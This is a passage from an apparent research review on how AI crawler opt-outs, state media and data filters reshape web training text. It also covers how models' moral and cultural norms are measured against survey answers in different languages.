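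Losing good sources doesn't necessarily make the remaining text worse by every measure. Over 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages, came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Yet the share of FineWeb that met FineWeb-Edu's educational standard rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

Partisan sites also use a different moral vocabulary, which matters more for norms. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appear together unusually often in partisan text. "Young" went with "God", "church" and "men" on right-leaning sites, and with "people", "women" and "black" on left-leaning ones. "Transgender" went with "children", "women" and "school" on the right, and with "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights" on the left. A training set with more text from both sides would contain more moral argument and more sharply opposed positions,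 though the two sides might partly cancel out in a model's average answer. The political scale is based on American voters, so these results don't show how the balance of opinion changes within Indian or Nigerian text.

Licensing deals also make the mix of outlets differ between developers. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of other AI companies. A model from a developer without such deals could therefore learn about France from a noticeably different set of French writers.

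### Government media in the remaining text

State media are a clearer case than partisan sites, because their text often has an obvious purpose and the change has been large. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. They found 118 million, or 58 million after removing repeat captures of the same page. They sorted the outlets into two groups using labels from State Media Monitor, a database of public and state media. "Independent" outlets, such as the BBC, are publicly funded or managed but make their own editorial decisions, while governments control the editorial line of "controlled" outlets.

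In English crawls, the share of state media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Opt-outs can explain only the last part of this rise. In late 2016 the controlled share jumped from under 40% to about 60% because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. The paper attributes the later jump, which it dates to 2024, to publishers opting out, because independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less.

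Their counts for individual crawls allow a rough check. The last crawl of 2023 contained about 180,000 independent pages and 440,000 controlled ones. By June 2025 there were only about 20,000 independent pages, but still around 350,000 controlled ones. These estimates come from rounded percentages, but rounding could not plausibly explain the much steeper fall in independent pages.

The authors inferred opt-outs from these counts without inspecting the outlets' robots.txt files. Other evidence makes the inference reasonable, at least for the first part of the jump. The controlled share rose from 70% to 81% between the last crawl of 2023 and the first of 2024. In nearly the same months, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, the proportion of reputable news sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler rose from 5% to 33%. The controlled share rose again in early 2025, from 85% to 91%,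 but the proportion of sites barring the crawler barely changed between January and May. A few big broadcasters could have caused this second rise on their own. Outlets in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States supply about three quarters of the independent English pages in the dataset.

Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's status can change. The most important case is the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, which State Media Monitor moved from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels there is still a rise, from 33% to 82%, but it ends at a lower figure. The "controlled" category is also broad, and includes Al Jazeera and Singapore's state media as well as Russia's RT. State media of both kinds make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of all pages in the English crawls, so even a complete change in their make-up would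 affect few of those pages.

If foreign broadcasters such as the BBC and Australia's ABC opt out and Vietnam's state press doesn't, a larger share of the remaining English text about Vietnam will come from Vietnamese rather than Western sources, but much of that text will give the government's view. A model trained on it might learn an official version of Vietnamese norms that many Vietnamese people may not share.

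Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. In the articles that Li and colleagues compared, Russia's state-controlled outlets supplied 215,984 in English and Ukraine's only 4,066. In their own languages the numbers were much closer, at 31,000 and 17,951. The Russian outlets wrote in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. A developer who removed duplicates and honoured every opt-out would still have far more English text with the Russian wording than with the Ukrainian.

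State media make up a larger share of the data in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. In both languages, nearly 60% of those state media pages come from controlled outlets, and most of the rest from outlets without a label. Controlled outlets therefore supply roughly 10% of all Uyghur pages in the dataset and 5% of all Belarusian pages, far above their share in English.

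State media supply 7.0% of the pages in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger, and almost all of those pages come from independent outlets. The dataset contains only 323 state media pages from Nigeria in languages other than English, so nearly all of this Hausa text must come from broadcasters outside Nigeria. If a few of them opted out, Hausa could lose several per cent of its web text without any Nigerian publisher being involved. It is hard to say whether their text counts as insider or outsider text, since a foreign broadcaster may employ Hausa journalists. India is nearly absent from the dataset because its state media work mostly through radio and television.

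### What chatbots read when they answer

Fewer sites block live retrieval than block training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot, but only 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request. The choice of sources matters for retrieval too.

Li and colleagues tested how state media affect answers about disputed territories. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 territories, putting each question in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. The models answered first without retrieved text, then with passages from Wikipedia, and then with passages from state media. In one setup, models answering a question in Russian, for example, received passages only from Russian outlets. In another, they received passages from the pooled media of all the claimants, whatever the language of the question.

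The main measure was the gap between languages in how often a model agreed with Wikipedia about who controls a territory. If a model agrees 80% of the time in the controlling country's language but only 40% in rival countries' languages, the gap is (80 − 40)/40, or 100%. When each question drew only on one country's English-language state media, the gap exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Passages from the same countries' native-language media had a weaker effect. The researchers suspect that media for foreigners are more polarising and that models adopt claims in English more readily, but they didn't separate the two explanations.

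Pooling the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of the 16 settings that used state media and rose in only 2, and the largest drops came from the pooled sources. The experiment tested 2024 models on territorial claims rather than moral norms, but it shows that the make-up of a small pool of sources can change what a model tells people who ask the same question in different languages. This happens without retraining, unlike the effects of state media in training data, which other experiments have examined.

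In that experiment the researchers chose the sources, but *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) examined which outlets AI systems choose themselves. It found that the systems' citations were concentrated in fewer outlets than readers' visits. For five widely used systems, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that sums the squared market shares, was between 1.23 and 2.08 times as high for citations as for traffic in the typical country.

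The language of the question affected which outlets the systems cited. When users asked in their country's own language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same amount of traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to the country's own media for these questions, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. A separate collection of answers to English prompts showed no clear preference for state-controlled media.

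The figure of 1.65 reflects how rarely chatbots cited commercial outlets, rather than extra citations of state media. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 0.61 times. Opt-outs and paywalls could explain the shortfall, but Carragher and Carley didn't test either explanation. Their sample was also small, with 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Russia and China account for most of the effect. In a country-by-country test of the same data, the range of uncertainty included both a strong preference for state media and a strong aversion to them. The result is a good reason to study more countries, but it doesn't yet establish a general rule about how chatbots choose sources.

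### What filters remove

Opt-outs are often not the main reason that text is missing. Developers also filter out web text that looks low in quality, harmful or in the wrong language, and these filters affect some groups more than others.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creator. They used these descriptions to infer where many of the creators came from and what they did, then ran ten common filters on other pages of the same sites. One filter, a set of rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, checks features such as length, repetition and symbols. It removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern America and Northern Europe.

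That gap of four or five points can matter more than opt-outs. If the 600 insider documents about marriage in the earlier example were South Asian and the 400 outsider ones North American, these rules alone would leave 420 insider and 296 outsider documents. The insider share would fall from 60% to 58.7%, a bigger drop than the 3% effective withdrawal caused.

The rules also affected occupations unequally, removing 16% of pages by people who called themselves counsellors and 42% of those by jewellery designers, whose sites often consist of pictures and product names. Text that advises people how to live may therefore be more likely than most to pass this kind of filter. Filters that check whether a page is in English can discard English text from regions where people mix languages on one page.

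Another common method scores each page by how closely it resembles a collection of text chosen as examples of good writing. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on language models and their users, filters that use Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit as their examples tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Such a filter would probably keep a national newspaper and drop a village forum, but the newspaper is more likely than the forum to opt out.

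In the 100-document example, removing 15 documents by ordinary insiders raises acceptance to 43.5%, while the publishers' opt-outs lower it to 37.9%. If both losses happen, acceptance is 41.7%, close to its starting value, but the insider share drops from 80% to 71.4%. Comparing average norms before and after would show almost no change, even though the region had lost 30 of its 80 documents.

Quality filters can also resemble opt-outs because they tend to keep or drop whole sites. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored about three million pages with ten filters and found that roughly half of the variation in scores was between sites rather than within them. Filters trained on English also differed in how they scored non-English sites. For example, DCLM gave the typical non-English site a far higher score than the typical English one, and a filter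 from the Nemotron-CC dataset did the reverse. A developer's choice between two respectable filters could therefore change which languages lose most of their sites.

Safety filters remove less text, but they focus on subjects where norms are most disputed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mentioned identifiable people. A list of banned words, mostly sexual, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The other four safety filters removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, though usually a larger share for women than for men. The two quality filters removed 11% to 45%, and men lost the larger share.

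A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined English sentences that at least one of four safety filters had flagged. The same kind of word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while two other filters flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. The result therefore depends heavily on which filter a developer picks. Because the percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show that the list deletes nearly all text about Central America. Two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged.

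Both audits counted the people a text mentions, not who wrote it. A hostile article about transgender people and a memoir by a transgender person each count as a mention, although they express opposite norms. Removing only the hostile articles would make the remaining text more accepting of transgender people, while removing only the memoirs would make it less accepting.

Outsiders can rarely tell which filters a commercial model's developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released their filter code and that recent reports tended to describe the filters only in general terms. If a region's forums or newspapers are missing from a commercial model's training data, there is usually no way to know whether their owners opted out or a filter removed them.

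## How are a model's norms measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

Developers seldom reveal which texts they removed, but anyone can ask a finished model questions. Most studies of models' norms use questions that people in many countries have already answered, usually in the World Values Survey, and check whose answers are similar to the model's. This method can detect an effect of opt-outs on a model's norms only if the effect is large enough.

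### One question from start to finish

One of the survey's questions is whether employers should prefer "people of this country" to immigrants when jobs are scarce. Respondents choose one of five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", or say they don't know. Interviewers can read this out as written, but a model has no country for the phrase to refer to. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told models to answer their survey questions as "an average human being". Other researchers name a country or leave the question unchanged.

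The researcher also has to choose which language to ask the questions in. The survey's organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used these official versions, so its models received the same wording as the human respondents. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a model to translate the questions and native speakers to check the translations.

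A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers want a distribution of answers. One way to get this is to ask repeatedly and count the answers. Atari and colleagues, whose work *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises, collected 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5. Durmus and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each option as its next token. Liu and colleagues asked their models to state a whole distribution, such as 31% for the first option and 4% for the second, because stated distributions had matched human opinion best in earlier tests.

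These methods measure slightly different things. If a model answers "agree" in 60 of 100 tries, the 60% reflects randomness in its output, which developers can adjust with a setting, and not the share of any group that agrees. A stated distribution is closer to an estimate of what people think, so it may show what a model has learned about a norm rather than which norm it expresses.

To measure human norms, researchers calculate the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer, usually leaving out "don't know" responses and weighting the sample to resemble the population. Each country in the latest survey wave has more than 1,000 respondents.

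### Calculating a distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It suits answers with a natural order, because moving someone from "agree" to "disagree strongly" counts for more than moving them to "neither". For a question with N options, let F_k be the share of people who chose one of the first k options and G_k the same share for the model. Divided by its largest possible value, the distance is

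W = (|F_1 − G_1| + … + |F_{N−1} − G_{N−1}|) / (N − 1)

W is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when everyone answers at one end of the scale and the model always answers at the other. Liu and colleagues use 1 − W, averaged over all questions, as their alignment score.

Here are invented answers to the jobs question from a divided country and two models:

| Answer | Country | Model A | Model B |
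|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree strongly | 35% | 0% | 45% |
| 2. Agree | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3. Neither | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 4. Disagree | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 5. Disagree strongly | 35% | 0% | 25% |
| Average answer | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The country's running totals after the first four options are 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Model A's are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the differences are 0.35, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35. They add up to 1.6, and dividing by 4 gives a distance of 0.40. Model B's running totals are each 0.10 above the country's, so its distance is 0.4 / 4 = 0.10.

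Model A's average matches perfectly and Model B's is slightly off, but Model B is four times as close when measured by the distance. Model A always gives an answer that only one person in ten would give, and its average matches only because the two camps balance each other.

The example also shows why studies that collect a single answer report large gaps, since no single answer can come closer to this country's answers than 0.40. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared single answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with the distributions of human answers to 101 questions. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. Part of that gap would remain even if a model always gave the country's most typical answer.

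Other measures can rank the same models differently. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", the distance is the same for a model that always answers "agree" as for one that always answers "disagree strongly". Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found only a weak correlation between two other common measures on the same survey data. A finding that holds under only one measure is therefore hard to trust.

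### Whose answers the models resemble

Durmus and colleagues gave one Anthropic model 2,556 questions, 353 of them from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On a given question, though, its answers could differ widely from those of people in even the most similar countries. When the model had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the human surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

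Tao and colleagues took ten questions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use to place countries on a map, and put them in English to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and gender equality. All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

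The study also tested "cultural prompting", in which the model answers as an average person born and living in a named country. Compared with answering as an unspecified human, this lowered GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

Naming a country in the question can also lead a model to give a stereotyped answer. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had given that answer.

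The cultural map is a loose measure of norms as this report defines them. Only two of its ten questions, those on homosexuality and abortion, are about whether conduct can be justified. Others are about happiness, trust in people or national pride. The map's two axes account for just 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model could have the same position on the map as a country and still answer differently from its people about divorce.

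Newer models still lean the same way, but the pattern is less simple. Liu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 on 144 questions in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) more closely than Egypt (0.786), and it did not match China especially well. The researchers also compared each country with the average of all countries' answers. This average matched Chile better than the model did, so a high score may partly reflect how typical a country's opinions are.

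*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) put the map questions to four newer models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8. With no country named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from those of the 40 countries studied. The centre of the map is 0.40 units from the average country, so these default answers matched the countries worse than a world average would. Naming the country cut the distance by more than half, but every model except Gemini still placed countries too far toward self-expression.

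Asking a model to answer in a role unrelated to nationality doesn't remove its cultural lean. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open-weight models to answer as members of 234 occupations. Finance and security jobs shifted the answers toward secular values, but the answers for most fields of work stayed close to those of Protestant Europe.

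A model can be closer to Western countries than to any others and still be far from all of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten value dimensions. Most models were farther from their nearest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (a distance of 0.484). A map with two axes may make models look more like a real population than they are.

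None of these surveys shows what causes the lean. The model that Durmus and colleagues studied had learned mostly from English text and from the judgements of North American raters, and either could be responsible. AI opt-outs could have strengthened or weakened the lean later, but they can't be the original cause. Tao and colleagues found the pattern in GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and Durmus and colleagues published their results two months before OpenAI told site owners how to block GPTBot.

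### Option order and wording

A model's apparent values can change when only the layout of the question changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than this, so a different layout could have put the same model closer to a different country.

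*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 World Values Survey questions, altering each question in eleven ways and asking every version 25 times. All nine models were more likely to choose an option when it came last. Larger models were much more stable. In many conditions, the two largest gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change on more than half of the questions, while the smallest did so on fewer than 5%. Most models were also less stable on longer scales, so answers to questions such as the one on divorce, which has a ten-point scale, may be less reliable.

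Estimates of how much the order of answer options affects a model's answers vary widely. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Claude models predicted individual people's survey answers from their demographic details. On the World Values Survey, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet's predictions and 22.6% of the smaller Claude Haiku's. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Kamal, Patwary and colleagues measured how often a model gave its most common answer across versions of a question. On questions about values and opinions, this rate was 0.888 when they paraphrased the instructions but 0.328 when they shuffled the options.

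The second figure looks too low. When the options were shuffled, consistency was also only 0.485 on factual questions, where a model that knows the answer should pick it wherever it appears. The scoring may have counted some answers as changed when the model had picked the same option in a new position.

Averaging over many questions removes part of the instability. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, found a correlation of 0.93 between models' average scores with the answer options in normal order and in reversed order. The average change was 0.03, with an uncertainty range from −0.06 to 0.13. The scores are stable enough to rank models but less reliable for detecting a small shift.

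*The Generation Gap* (2024) gives weaker evidence that the measurements are reliable. Across eight versions of the prompt, answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions were inconsistent. For 95.5% of questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours, but on a four-point scale these can cover three of the four possible answers.

Instability matters less when a study compares two models given the same prompts, as an opt-out study would. If the order of the options pushes both models eight points toward "disagree", the difference between them doesn't change. The critique by Khan and colleagues is therefore most serious for claims that a model "is" close to some country. However, the bias toward the last option varies in strength between models, and removing training text might alter it, so researchers still need to randomise the order. *QSTN* (2025), a software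 tool for running surveys on models, automates this, along with changes to labels and wording.

### Forced choices and real conversations

People rarely give a chatbot five numbered options when they ask it for moral guidance. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when they did not have to choose an option, and different answers again when they could reply freely.

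Khan and colleagues showed that a model's measured preferences can depend heavily on whether it is offered a neutral option. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they made the model choose between countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choice might still reveal a faint tendency, but calling that tendency the model's norm would be misleading.

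Letting models decline to answer creates a different problem, because they don't decline at random. In tests by Rupprecht and colleagues, one small Qwen model gave no usable answer to questions about elections 91.3% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to at least 96% of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 79% to 86%, depending on the prompt. If withdrawing a region's text made a model refuse more often, its average over the remaining answers might change for that reason alone.

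Changing the task can affect the results as much as changing the answer options. Models match a country's answers more closely when researchers ask them to predict those answers than when the prompt only says that the user lives there. An opt-out study that used only predictions would test what a model knows about local norms, and could miss a change in the advice it gives people.

A more realistic test would ask the model to advise someone in its own words, such as a woman in Lucknow who is thinking of leaving her husband, and have people rate how far the advice treats divorce as justified. The evidence is mixed on whether open answers are more stable than closed ones. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that classifying open answers afterwards was among the most consistent methods when the researchers reversed the scale, and that token probabilities, which Durmus and colleagues used,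 were among the least consistent. In *AuAu*, though, results from the normal and reversed orders correlated less for open answers (0.73) than for closed ones (0.93). Using both kinds of question would show whether a shift found in the survey also appears in the advice.

### Old surveys and divided countries

The latest wave of the World Values Survey dates from 2017 to 2022, but models' answers about a country often best match an older wave. Daryani and colleagues checked which past wave each model's answers matched best when the prompt named a country but no year. On average, Claude's best match was 7.0 years older than the country's latest survey, GPT's 6.0, Qwen's 4.7 and Gemini's 4.5. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

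This lag is a problem for research on opt-outs, because opt-outs may leave a model with outdated information about a region. Comparing models with a survey from 2018 may not reveal this, and could even make the outdated model look better aligned than a more current one. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking a new sample of people the same questions around the time they test the models.

National results also don't show disagreement within countries, a limitation Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Comparing a model with a smaller group is possible but less precise. In a sample of 1,000, a minority that makes up a tenth of the population has about 100 respondents. If half the respondents agree with a statement, the standard error is five percentage points for the minority and 1.6 for the whole sample. The model's match with a religious or regional minority is therefore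 much less certain than its match with the nation, even though opt-outs might affect the minority more.

### When better alignment means less variety

Training a model to match survey answers can raise its alignment score while making its answers more uniform. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries and then had them answer as particular people, described by country, age, education and other details. Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity, which they measured as the average difference between the answers for people from different countries, fell from at least 17.5 to below 11. Among the real respondents it was 37.9.

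The way such studies score alignment helps to explain this. Suppose 60% of a group approves of something and 40% disapproves. A model that always answers "approve" agrees with a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, while a model that gives each answer in the right proportion agrees only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model therefore gets the higher score when a study matches answers to individuals, as this one does, even though it never gives the minority's answer. The second does better if the study instead measures the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the group's, which is 0 for the second model and 0.40 for the first.

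The trained models drifted toward common answers. They favoured the most common human answer to a question about how often people attend religious services, even though only 39% of respondents had given it. The researchers suggest that training reduces many cultures to a few internal patterns. These models were small, so larger ones may keep more variety.

Larger models seem to have become better at telling countries apart. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of the scale. In the 2026 tests by Daryani and colleagues, Gemini and GPT spread countries about as widely as the survey did on both axes of the map, though Claude still placed them closer together on the traditional–secular axis. A model can separate countries without reproducing the disagreements within them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*,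 11 of the 21 models listed in detail varied less across repeated queries than people did within any country.

Opt-outs could also narrow the range of a model's answers without changing the average, because losses from different groups of writers can cancel out, as they nearly did in the earlier example of 100 documents about unmarried couples. A study therefore needs to report the spread of answers as well as the average.

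### How precise a measure has to be

Opt-outs by publishers alone lowered acceptance in that example from 40% to 37.9%, a shift of about two percentage points. Even if a model followed its training data exactly, a study would have to detect a change that small. If researchers put one question n times to each of two models and a share p of the answers accept the practice, the standard error of the difference between the models is

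√(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.4 and 25 answers from each model, as many as Rupprecht and colleagues collected for each version of a question, the standard error of the difference between the models is 13.9 points. With 1,000 answers from each, it is 2.2 points, still larger than a two-point shift. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size at the usual 5% significance level requires about 9,400 answers from each model. These can be spread over 100 questions on related norms, with about 94 answers per question, provided the shift is similar for all of them.

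Collecting more answers to the same prompt doesn't reduce the error caused by its wording. Suppose the difference between the two models varies across wordings with a standard deviation of five points. Averaging over 50 wordings reduces the resulting standard error to 0.7 points, which is low enough to detect a two-point shift. With ten wordings, as in the study by Tao and colleagues, it would be 1.6 points.

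This level of precision is achievable. Daryani and colleagues found a difference of 0.04 between Gemini's and GPT's accuracy (uncertainty range 0.017 to 0.065), on a map where countries span about 1.4 units in each direction. But they averaged over 40 countries. A study of one region can't do that, so it needs more questions and more wordings. Khan and colleagues recommend fixing such choices before seeing any results, because with so many possible formats, it is easy to find one that shows an effect.

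An opt-out study should report how a model's answers changed as well as how closely they match those of the region's people. If 40% of people in a region accept a practice and the model's acceptance rises from 38% to 42%, its norms have moved four points but its alignment score has stayed the same.

Two models trained on identical text from different random starting points can also give somewhat different answers, and a better questionnaire won't remove that difference. If such models routinely differ by three points, a two-point gap between a model trained with a region's text and one trained without it doesn't show that the text made a difference.

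## Do a model's norms follow a region's language and text?

If a region's text shapes the norms a model expresses, the model's answers should differ between languages roughly as the speakers of those languages do. A model trained on a region's own text should also match that region's people better than a foreign model does. Researchers have tested both predictions on existing models, without removing any training text. Their results are evidence about the last of the four links, between the training text and the finished model's answers.

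### How a norm can belong to a language

A model can learn a norm that no text states outright, as in the earlier example of stories in which a woman who leaves her husband brings shame on her family. Some of what it learns stays tied to one language because it concerns particular words and the words around them. But the model uses the same internal numbers for every language, and sentences with similar meanings tend to produce similar patterns in them, so a judgement learned from English text can turn up in a Hindi answer.

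A simple formula shows what this could mean for opt-outs. Let L be the share of documents in the user's language that accept a practice, M the share across all languages, and s the weight of what the model carries over between languages. The model would then accept the practice in this share of its answers:

(1 − s)L + sM

Nobody has measured s, and real models may not mix the two this simply. As an invented example, suppose M is 60% and s is 0.5. In each of two regions, local writers accept the practice in 30% of their documents, while everyone else accepts it in 60% of theirs. The first region has its own language, and its people wrote 90% of the text in that language. The second shares a language with many other regions, as Nigeria does with English, Bolivia with Spanish and Tunisia with Arabic, and its people wrote 5% of the text in that language. Half of each region's documents then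 disappear, too few to change M.

| Acceptance in the model's answers | Region with its own language | Region with a shared language |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| After the withdrawal | 47.7% | 59.6% |
| After the withdrawal, if s also rises to 0.6 | 50.2% | Not applicable |

The region with its own language loses little from the change in the mix, because most of the remaining text is still local. The larger danger is that so little text remains in its language that the model relies more on other languages, which a rise in s represents. In the region with a shared language, the model's answers are already far from local opinion, and the withdrawal hardly matters. It would matter more when a user there names the country, because the model then has to draw on the much smaller amount of text about that place.

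### The same question in different languages

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) compared one multilingual model with separate models for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The researchers put verbs into questions about whether one should do something, and found the direction in each model's internal representations along which these questions differed most. An action's position along that direction was its moral score, from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The multilingual model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the language.

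The norms were largely similar across languages. The separate models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 even though they had learned from different text. In the multilingual model, German and English were more strongly correlated (0.95, compared with 0.89 between the separate models), as were Chinese and English. The authors take this as a sign of interference from English. Arabic and Czech, which had the least data in the multilingual model, were less strongly correlated there than in the separate models (0.78, compared with 0.89).

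These correlations probably overstate how much moral judgement the languages share. The researchers had tuned every model on versions of the same English dataset, and the verbs came from an earlier study that was not looking for cultural differences. The researchers therefore also gave the models a moral questionnaire that people in several countries had answered. The models' scores differed between languages, but not in the way the human answers did.

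Some of the differences were mistakes. The multilingual model gave the German phrase "Pures Gift", which means "pure poison", a favourable score of 0.65, probably because the German word looks like the English "gift". The German-only model scored it at −0.61. If opt-outs left a language with very little text, models might make more mistakes like this in that language, as well as express more foreign norms. These were small models that predate ChatGPT, but *One Model, Many Morals* found a similar mismatch in much newer ones.

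Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. In one of their four datasets, people from each language community had judged the dilemmas in their own language. The models' agreement with these local judgements, measured as accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Asking in Hindi did not produce the judgements of Hindi speakers. The models may have understood the Hindi dilemmas less well, so the low score doesn't show that they gave American judgements instead.

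In one model's explanations for its choices, weighing consequences was the most common approach in five of the six languages, while duty was the most common in Hindi. The researchers also checked whether the values of the people who had judged the dilemmas, such as how much they cared about loyalty or authority, predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these values did.

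Farid and colleagues also traced answers back to training documents. They used OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public, and OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and that data. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers were part of such matches, and the share was similarly low in other languages. The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer (89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish), and for Chinese, Hindi and Russian most also came from the corresponding part of the world. Farid and colleagues conclude that models draw on local sources but apply much the same moral reasoning everywhere.

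The tracing supports only part of that conclusion. A search for identical wording will almost always match a Hindi phrase to a Hindi page, so it would miss a judgement that the model learned in English and expressed in Hindi. The authors also caution that a match does not show that a document caused an answer. The small overlap does suggest that a model's moral answers rarely repeat particular documents. If so, a single publisher's withdrawal would probably change those answers little.

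### Advice and political writing

Survey-style dilemmas may not show how models advise people. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as those about arranged marriage and duties to parents. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the user's country would suggest.

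The size of that gap is doubtful, because the audit compares advice on a dilemma with answers to a loosely related survey question. For example, it compares advice on arranged marriage with people's views on divorce. The effect of language is easier to interpret, since both versions of a prompt are compared with the same survey answers. When users named their country, writing in its language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more group-oriented and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not clearly change.

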